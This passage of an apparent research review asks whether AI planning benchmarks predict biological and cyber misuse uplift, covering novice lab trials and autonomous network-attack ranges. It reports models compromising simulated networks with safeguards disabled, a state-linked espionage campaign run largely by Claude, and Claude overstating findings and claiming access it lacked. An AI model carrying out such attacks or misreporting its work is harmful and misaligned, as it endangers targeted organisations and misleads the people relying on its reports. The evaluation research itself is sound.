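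- Running a whole procedure in the right order, and recognising common failures, takes weeks to months.
- Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

They argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it. As evidence that these skills can be learned, they cite the 131,500 American biology degrees awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an annual biological engineering competition. They add that many procedures work despite a fair amount of error.

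Most of those students had teachers, but Active Site's novices did not, so its trial is a better test of what people can learn alone. It partly supports Jia and colleagues. Growing cells requires clean technique and a trained eye, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it difficult. More than half of the control group managed it without AI. The group with AI models did much worse at DNA assembly than at growing cells, and many of them failed at the part done on a computer.

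Other results fit the older view better. Only 12% of the control group produced the virus, and in DNA assembly, most people with a workable approach still failed. The 156 hours are about four weeks of full-time work, and Jia and colleagues expect a novice to need weeks or months to run a whole procedure reliably. Low completion rates after four weeks are therefore consistent with both their account and the view that practical skill is a serious obstacle for anyone in a hurry. The trial can't settle whether the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills, because Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and ran the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

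The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, which is physical work, while the models often made mistakes in choosing DNA components, which is digital analysis. The reanalysis therefore also complicates a common summary of the evidence, suggested by Chan and colleagues, that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A plausible reason, offered by Hong and colleagues, is that participants could easily get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, whereas DNA assembly required answers specific to their sequences.

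In a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, novices with an AI model did better than those without, but the pilot had too few participants to show whether the model helped. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who spent about three days trying to get harmless bacteria to make a protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in four.

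After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the control group, but the successes it describes across both attempts add up to two. Experts advised people who got stuck, so neither group's success rate shows what a novice could do alone.

The Los Alamos researchers also watched people use the models. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Using o1 seemed to solve that problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. None of the question sets in the last section would have revealed either problem, because the first depends on the equipment in the room and the second on how much a person can read while working.

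### Trials with experts

A model whose mistakes mislead novices may still help people who can spot them. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that biology experience changed the models' effect on how well participants grew cells, but almost everyone in their trial was a beginner.

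Several developers have run trials that tested experts on written plans instead of laboratory work. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. In the safety tests reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported fractional scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without.

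Anthropic's experts also worked much faster with its models. But according to Hindustan Times, every plan contained critical errors that would have made it fail in a real experiment. If one critical error is enough to ruin an experiment, p0 and p1 were both zero for these plans as written, so the models provided no uplift in completing the task. The higher scores may still matter, because a plan with two critical errors is closer to working than one with six, and an expert might find the last two in the laboratory. Nobody can tell from written plans how often an expert would find them.

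When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often elaborated on it instead of suggesting something else. One evaluator noted that Mythos had recommended steps that would guarantee failure. Planning puzzles don't test whether a model will go along with a user's bad idea, because the rules are fixed and there is no user to please.

Laboratory trials with experts would be harder to run. METR notes that teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. Torres told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether models give more help to laboratory experts or to people who are very skilled at using AI.

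### Would newer models do better?

The Active Site and Los Alamos trials used models from 2024 and 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely, at least for DNA assembly. But bad advice was only one obstacle, and even in the optimistic calculation above, completion of the core tasks rose only to about 11%.

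Forecasters expected little change. Parry and colleagues told them the 2025 results and asked about a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast of the completion rate for people with models was 7% in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. The forecasters answered before the reanalysis showed how often the models chose the wrong components. Better models are more likely to raise the completion rate if those errors kept it low than if poor manual skill did. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

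A single follow-up with the latest models would show whether uplift has grown, but it wouldn't reveal much about which benchmarks predict uplift, because newer models are better at almost everything. To find that out, researchers would need to compare models with different strengths, such as one that is better at planning than at DNA analysis and another with the reverse profile. Each model would need its own group of participants.

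Time and staff are bigger obstacles to running these trials than money. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for creating VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still track what people can do, and using benchmarks alone for models released in between.

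METR also points out that adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are there, but this leaves fewer people for each comparison. If Active Site had split its 153 participants between a control group and four models, each group would have had about 30 people. Without AI, 55% could grow cells. With groups of 30, researchers could reliably detect an improvement only if a model raised that rate to about 86%.

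## Do planning scores predict end-to-end cyberattack performance?

A novice in a biology laboratory has to turn a model's advice into physical work, but in a cyberattack the model can do the work itself, so researchers can test it on a whole attack against a simulated network. Planning should matter more here, because the model has to choose every step. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for developers, suggest that whole attacks require abilities that tests of single skills don't measure. Planning is probably one of them, but scores on whole attacks also depend on reliability and recovery from errors, and none of these tests measures planning separately.

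### From questions to real networks

Cyber evaluations form a rough ladder, and each rung adds something that the one below leaves out.

| Kind of test | What the model does | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set, such as WMDP's security section | Answers questions | Knowledge | Using the knowledge |
| Isolated challenge | Exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag" | Tools, and feedback from a working system | Getting from one system to the next |
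| Multi-step range | Works through a simulated network towards a distant goal | Choosing a route, keeping track, getting out of dead ends | Usually, anyone defending the network |
| Real operation | Attacks a real organisation | Live defenders, unfamiliar systems, the risk of getting caught | A comparison with what the attacker could have done alone |

AISI adopted more realistic tests as models improved. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that isolated challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. Scores on them were also nearing the maximum. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level isolated challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing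 existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin said his firm had found public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025.

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark falls between a cyber range and a real operation. It uses real phones, databases and networks with their defences in place, and Irregular plants no weaknesses in them. Many attempts succeed only partly, so Irregular hides markers in each system to detect progress. For example, it may install an app with a unique name on a phone. If a model working inside the phone's browser outputs that name, it has accessed information the browser should have blocked, and it earns partial credit (Help Net Security, *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, 2026).

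### The 32-step range

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI counts how many steps each attempt completes and how many attempts complete all 32.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

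Ten attempts are too few to distinguish these models reliably. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would still arise about a quarter of the time. The results also depend on how many tokens the evaluator allows. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and Mythos's performance was still improving near that limit.

Expert-level scores on isolated challenges predicted these results better than apprentice-level scores did. On AISI's apprentice-level tasks, Mythos scored more than 85%, which the trade publication UC Today describes as broadly comparable with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, yet Mythos got six steps further than Opus 4.6 on the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Mythos were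 also the first two models to finish the range.

But a good score on isolated tasks didn't guarantee a good result on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), matched Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 isolated tasks. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

### What whole attacks add

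Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation done with OpenAI, lets readers compare the same two models at several levels of the ladder.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

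Astra more than doubled Sol's results on whole scenarios and real systems, although Sol was already close to the maximum on some isolated tasks. An analyst with only the isolated-task scores would have badly underestimated the difference between the models.

Irregular designed the multi-stage scenarios to test planning, adaptation and recovery from failures, but, as with time horizons, the score doesn't show which of these improved. The gain could even come from making fewer slips, with no improvement in planning. A model that succeeds at each of eight steps 85% of the time completes all eight 27% of the time (0.85⁸). If it succeeded at each step 94% of the time, it would complete all eight 61% of the time. These figures are hypothetical, because Irregular doesn't report Sol's and Astra's success rates for each step.

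The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The later version of Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, half as often as it finished The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. If all the steps within each range were equally hard, Mythos's chance of failing each step would be about 16% in Cooling Tower and 1.6% in The Last Ones. The earlier version never finished Cooling Tower, and it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

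Experts have trouble predicting difficulty too. Irregular rates each FrontierCyber challenge before any model attempts it, using features such as the strength of the defences and the number of steps in a working attack. Sol solved 14% of the challenges rated easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the top category, so the ratings did identify the most difficult challenges, but below that level they did little to predict which ones Sol would fail. By contrast, longer plans were a good predictor of failure for o1-preview in Blocksworld.

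### An early attempt to score planning separately

In May 2024, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported that none of the models it had tested could plan and carry out long sequences of actions for complex tasks. The models also did poorly on hard challenges, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* concluded from both results that language models were probably not much help to attackers. This is similar to the argument that low planning scores are reassuring, but its premise no longer held by April 2026, when Mythos finished the 32-step range.

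Later in 2024, the institute tried to assess attack planning as a separate skill. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, and the UK team divided cyber ability into nine areas. These included attack planning, defined as identifying the steps of a complex operation, and attack execution, defined as carrying out long tasks that need several skills. Reviewers rated each task's difficulty in every area it involved, on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state.

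The UK team reported planning and execution together. It found o1 competent at the level of a technical person with no security training, but o1 completed none of the tasks rated at apprentice level or above. The team drew no strong conclusion because it hadn't designed the tests to cover planning and execution thoroughly.

The tasks made it hard to separate planning from other skills. Reviewers gave one example task the lowest difficulty rating for planning and execution but a higher one for finding weaknesses, so a model that could plan it perfectly might still fail. The UK team acknowledged this and noted that skills usually correlate across tasks. It also expected attack planning and execution to correlate with long-horizon planning in software, but did not test this.

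The US team tested o1 and several other models on 40 public challenges, with ten attempts at each. o1 solved 45% of them at least once. o1-preview, which had recently solved almost every standard Blocksworld problem, solved 35%, the same share as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model.

### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI also calculates time horizons with a method similar to METR's. The method uses isolated tasks, an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

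In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

It will be hard to find out with the same tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

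General measures have risen more steadily. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos is included. Naam estimates that each doubling corresponds to about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the 4.2-month rate implies a rise of about 14 points a year. Tracking only the software horizon or the index would have shown the direction of cyber progress but not the jump in spring 2026.

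The jump could have happened even if cyber skill did not outpace general ability. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of lengths over which METR's tasks hardly became more difficult. If AISI's tasks have a similar range, a steadily improving model would cross it quickly, and its horizon would appear to jump. AISI regards cyberattack ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, a planning score would track cyber ability reasonably well as long as both kept rising with general ability, but it would add little to what a measure of general ability already predicts.

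### A network with no planned route

The Last Ones has no defenders, and its designers planted a route through it. AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI spent five months building it to simulate the well-protected network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

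On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved a cyber range harder than The Last Ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its attempts that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol had achieved the best result of any model in earlier tests on The Last Ones, so even a good score on one range didn't predict success on a harder one.

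The models had to work out for themselves what was possible. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI observed them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools. This is more like ARC-AGI-3, where models must discover hidden rules, than Blocksworld, where every rule is stated in advance. GPT-6 Astra also did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, but with so few models, its strong results on both the range and the benchmark could simply reflect greater general ability.

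Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so they now differ in time and cost rather than success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Slater argues that new benchmarks should measure how much effort or money an attack takes, and an attacker choosing between these two models would care about the cost.

AISI listed several reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' standard protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most companies rely on. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

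The most important omission is a security team. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack. Irregular also found almost no difference between Sol and Astra in avoiding detection, at 51% and 52%. The ranges may therefore show large gains partly because they leave out the skill that improved least. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

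AISI did not measure how much the models would help a person. But the user of a model that can complete an attack alone has to do very little. Under the conditions of Zero Energy, a novice who could start GPT-6.2 Astra would have roughly the model's chance of success, while the same novice working without AI would have almost none. A range result is much more direct evidence of uplift than a VCT score, because the user doesn't have to understand the model's answers or carry them out by hand. Outside the range, the novice would still need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, a way into a real network and some luck in getting past its defenders. Refusals may not stop attackers for long, since Haigh expects open-weight models with similar cyber abilities during 2027.

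### Which steps hold attackers back

A model can improve at a step that costs attackers very little. Google DeepMind researchers Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose a way to find the steps that matter:

1. Collect typical attacks. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative patterns.
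2. Divide each pattern into stages, and estimate what each stage costs a human attacker in time, labour and expertise, and how hard it is to repeat on a large scale.
3. Identify the bottlenecks, where attackers face the greatest difficulty.
4. Test models on those stages, and ask how far they could reduce the cost.

Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, with 5 spent on planning, 60 on finding a way in and 35 on everything else. A model that did all the planning would save 5 hours, while one that halved the time spent finding a way in would save 30. With these invented figures, even a perfect planning score would matter less than a moderate gain in another skill. This would not hold if the attacker had no workable plan, because the other 95 hours would then achieve nothing.

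The researchers built 50 new challenges across the stages of an attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 12 of them but none of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that models of that time offered attackers more speed and scale but no disruptive change. That conclusion is well out of date, though the method is still current. They also found that AI could substantially help attackers avoid detection, a stage evaluators had neglected, which fits the later results. Their work confirmed the importance of measuring whether models can coordinate long attacks, so the approach doesn't rule out planning as a bottleneck.

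Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that no capability score measures risk by itself, because risk also depends on how often attackers would use the capability and how much damage they would do with it. Attackers might ignore an impressive capability if it doesn't save them money, help them reach more victims, reduce the expertise they need or get them past defences.

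They illustrate this with scam email. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in scams in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models write fluent messages cheaply. In another organisation's data, attacks fell sharply after a free provider of web addresses shut down, which suggests that writing the messages wasn't what limited scammers. Some scammers may even prefer unconvincing emails, because only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would not measure how much the model helps those scammers.

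Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may just have been slow to adopt the technology, and their data predate models that can carry out attacks alone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Attackers are evidently using AI, but we can't tell from incidents like these how many of the attacks would have succeeded without it.

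### Who did the planning in a real campaign?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign that used Claude. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each operation.

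The group chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude and approved the most important steps. Claude seems to have made many of the smaller decisions in between, such as what to try next after seeing a result. A low score on a planning test would have been little reassurance, because the group supplied the overall plan. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or claimed access it didn't have, which slowed the group down because people had to check its work.

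This is the developer's own account, and outsiders can't check it against the conversations it describes. The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, which doesn't measure uplift. A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without Claude, so Claude may mainly have helped it attack more of them at once.

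## Do planning and misuse-relevant performance come apart in the same models?

Researchers have rarely given the same model a planning puzzle, a troubleshooting test and a complete task. For example, GPT-4 took the early Blocksworld tests, o3 helped novices in Active Site's laboratory, and GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest cyber range. The clearest sign that planning and misuse-relevant performance can diverge would be a model that is strong on one and weak on the other.

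The table shows the scores of five models. One of the tests, LabBench, is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work up to a decision point and asked what the laboratory should do next. The score is the share of 20 to 22 yes/no criteria that each answer meets. A dash marks a missing score, though someone may have run the test.

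| Model | Planning puzzles | Time horizon (50%) | Knowledge or troubleshooting | End-to-end execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems | 4 minutes | – | – |
| o3 | – | – | 44% on VCT | Laboratory trial: 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| GPT-5 | 205 of 360 competition-level problems | Roughly 1.5 to 3 hours | – | Same trial, later weeks only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 | About 12 hours | – | 16 of 32 steps in The Last Ones |
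| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | About a working week (second-hand) | 40.8% on LabBench | Zero Energy: all 11 completed attempts |

GPT-5's horizon is a rough inference from its mixed results on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours.

We can't calculate a meaningful correlation from these scores. The puzzle column mixes three different tests, the execution column mixes three more, and o3 and GPT-5 share a single laboratory result. Only Opus 4.6 and Astra have scores on the same puzzles, and two models are too few to show a correlation because a straight line fits any two points. A single row can still be a counterexample to a claim that allows no exceptions.

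### Mismatches in both directions

Opus 4.6 solved almost none of ARC-AGI-3, yet it completed half the steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. Its puzzle score was therefore a very poor predictor of how it would perform in a long attack. One likely reason is that ARC-AGI-3 requires players to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, whereas corporate networks run on software that is covered extensively in models' training data.

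However, Opus 4.6's 0.50% was also the best score of any model when the puzzles came out. A correlation depends on how models score relative to one another, and Opus 4.6 did fairly well on the range, so its results could easily fit a positive correlation. In March, the puzzles were too hard to separate the leading models.

GPT-5 has the opposite mismatch. It solved one more competition-level problem than LAMA, a standard classical planner, but novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the core tasks no more often with AI models than without them. This is weaker evidence than the Opus result because GPT-5, released in August 2025, was available only in the trial's later weeks, and participants could choose other models. The trial's confidence interval also includes about 7 points of uplift.

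The two GPT-5 results also measure different things, because the model solved the puzzles alone but people did the laboratory work. Many novices failed at DNA assembly because they used the wrong components, so the models' planning may have been good enough while their sequence analysis was not.

Opus 4.6's scores are evidence against the idea that a model needs a high puzzle score to be dangerous, and GPT-5's are weaker evidence against the idea that a high puzzle score is enough. Even if both ideas are false, planning scores could still predict uplift fairly well on average.

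### Has the gap narrowed in later models?

In cyber, misuse-relevant performance has mostly tracked planning performance. Astra scores far higher than Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, and it also succeeded on Zero Energy, a network with no planned route through it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most planning problems in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, and SecureBio reports that it was also the first model to outscore every expert who had taken VCT, a biology troubleshooting test. Hindustan Times puts the latest models at 55% to 61% on VCT, about twice what novices scored with help from older models. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues also suggests that 2026 models give better advice, but no published laboratory trial has tested whether people's results have improved too.

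LabBench suggests that part of the gap remains. Astra met 40.8% of the criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three models scored between 18% and 30%. Reilly and colleagues report that the agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A model that is very good at puzzles can therefore still fail to make a good decision when it knows enough to make one.

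Real laboratory records are also much messier than puzzles such as Blocksworld, where a solver never has to determine which observations are correct. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes everyday laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

Low LabBench scores partly result from how Reilly and colleagues built the test. They reworked any task that a model could pass trivially, and they judged answers by what the laboratory decided, although another experiment might have been just as good. The test had only 20 tasks, and each agent tried each one once.

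SecureBio's experts had a better impression of GPT-5.5. When one of them described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. This is a single case, and the expert gave the model the aim, whereas LabBench agents had to work out from the records what mattered.

A trial by Reflection, an AI developer, is less informative than its conclusion suggests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used Reflection's Beam model with novices who used Kimi K3. Both groups wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, which graders scored against a 14-part rubric. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, citing a small sample and a significant outlier. Those problems make the result uncertain, but they don't show that uplift is absent. Comparing the two models also can't show how much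 either one helps, because two equally helpful models would produce equal scores.

### The general capability factor

Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on both puzzles and VCT could mean that planning helps with troubleshooting. It could also just mean that Gemini scores high on the general capability factor, the component that different benchmarks share.

A simple version of the theory writes a model's score on a benchmark as

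score = λ × g + e

Here g is the model's general ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark score depends on g, and e is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. Suppose scores and general ability have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the specific parts are unrelated. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their λ values. If a planning test has a λ of 0.9 and a virology test has a λ of 0.8, their scores will have a correlation of 0.72, even if skill at one doesn't directly help with the other.

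Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used this idea to find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to the same average and spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models. This is the first principal component, and each model's value on it is its capability score.
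3. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The first component accounted for 78.3% of the variation among 27 base models (models without chat training) and 70.8% among 26 chat models. These percentages are closely related to the average correlation between benchmarks. If 12 benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share is (1 + 11r) / 12. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 for the chat models, which would give a share of 70.2%, close to the 70.8% they found.

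The paper also tested WMDP, which measures knowledge that serves as a proxy for more dangerous material. Among the chat models, WMDP scores correlated with the capability score at 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for computer security. (The paper reports these as negative numbers because it counts a lower WMDP score as safer.) For comparison, students' math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815.

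Ren and colleagues' data show that more capable models answer more WMDP questions correctly. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that models' potential for weaponisation increases significantly as they become more capable. Training compute, where they knew or could estimate it, correlated with the biology score at 0.911. An analyst could therefore have forecast a model's score on hazardous biology questions about as well from its training compute as from 12 benchmarks. None of those benchmarks was a dedicated planning test, so the study didn't measure how closely planning performance correlates with the general factor.

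Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) correlated with capability at between −0.28 and −0.43 in the same chat models. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. A user's uplift depends on both what the model can do and whether it complies, so even a perfect measure of general ability would not fully predict uplift.

Studies of newer models also find a general factor, though its apparent size varies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (15 according to another passage on the same page) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with at least five models in common for each pair. Correlations between its capabilities index and individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96,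 with a median of 0.90.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component, general capability, accounts for only about half of the variation in scores. A much smaller second component separates models that are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from those with the reverse profile. Anthropic's Claude models are at one end and several OpenAI models are at the other. The second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch estimated many missing scores from similar models. Still, the result suggests that agent skills can improve somewhat separately from other abilities.

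Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

If the link between planning and troubleshooting is deep, a rising planning score would be evidence that troubleshooting was improving too, even if a general capability index provided the same information. If the link is contingent, the score would be evidence of this only while developers kept investing in both skills. A developer that trained a model mainly on puzzles would raise its planning score but might not make it more useful to an attacker.

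### How release dates create correlations

Planning and troubleshooting scores can also correlate just because newer models are better at both. The next table gives invented scores for twelve models, four from each of three years. Each pair lists the planning score first, then the troubleshooting score.

| Release year | Scores (planning, troubleshooting) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | (15, 10), (15, 20), (25, 10), (25, 20) | 0 |
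| 2025 | (45, 30), (45, 40), (55, 30), (55, 40) | 0 |
| 2026 | (75, 50), (75, 60), (85, 50), (85, 60) | 0 |
| All years | All twelve models | 0.94 |

Within each year, models with higher planning scores do no better at troubleshooting. In 2026, for example, the two models that score 85 on planning score 50 and 60 on troubleshooting, as do the two that score 75 on planning. The correlation across all twelve models is still 0.94, because the average scores for both skills rise every year. An analyst choosing between two 2026 models couldn't tell from their planning scores which is better at troubleshooting.

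Partial correlation measures how closely two scores are related once a third variable is taken into account. If r(PT) is the correlation between planning and troubleshooting, and r(PD) and r(TD) are their correlations with release date, the formula is

partial correlation = [r(PT) − r(PD) × r(TD)] / √[(1 − r(PD)²) × (1 − r(TD)²)]

In the invented data, planning scores correlate with release year at 0.98 and troubleshooting scores at 0.96. The two scores correlate with each other at 0.94, which is the product of those correlations, so release year accounts for the whole relationship and the partial correlation controlling for it is 0.

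The same formula can control for general ability instead of release date. Suppose a planning test correlates with the capability score at 0.9. WMDP's biology section correlates with that score at 0.875, so general ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.79 between planning and WMDP. If the observed correlation were 0.85, the partial correlation would be only about 0.30. This tests incremental validity, meaning whether planning scores help predict WMDP scores once general ability is accounted for. The result could be low even if planning matters, because planning may be part of what makes a model generally able.

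Epoch AI warns that this problem affects real data. Models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which helps explain why METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, correlate so highly with other benchmarks. Epoch's analysis includes time horizons for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench, by contrast, covers only models released since December 2024, so it may well rank some of them differently from other tests.

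Small samples make it hard to correct for the problem. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.98. With 26 models, the correlation of 0.875 for WMDP's biology section has an interval from about 0.74 to 0.94. These intervals are approximate and assume that the models are independent, although many come from the same few developers.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper about putting different benchmarks on one scale, gives another example. According to a reader's summary, single benchmarks predicted METR's horizons with a median R² of 0.62, worse than the paper's combined capability score. A few did better, but they shared at most 13 models with METR, so the summary attributes their success to noise.

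A high correlation can hide the fact that a test has saturated. If the planning test in the invented data had a maximum score of 75, all four 2026 models would score 75 and the test couldn't distinguish between them, but the correlation across all twelve models would still be 0.94. Ellison and colleagues found that many dual-use biology tasks no longer provide useful information, so a high correlation across old and new models may reveal very little about the newest ones.

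### Comparing models of the same generation

Models released at about the same time make a fairer comparison. In 2024, o1-preview was far ahead of ordinary chat models on Blocksworld but tied with one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on US AISI's public cyber challenges. Each solved 14 of the 40 challenges. With so few challenges, the true difference could be as large as about 20 percentage points in either direction.

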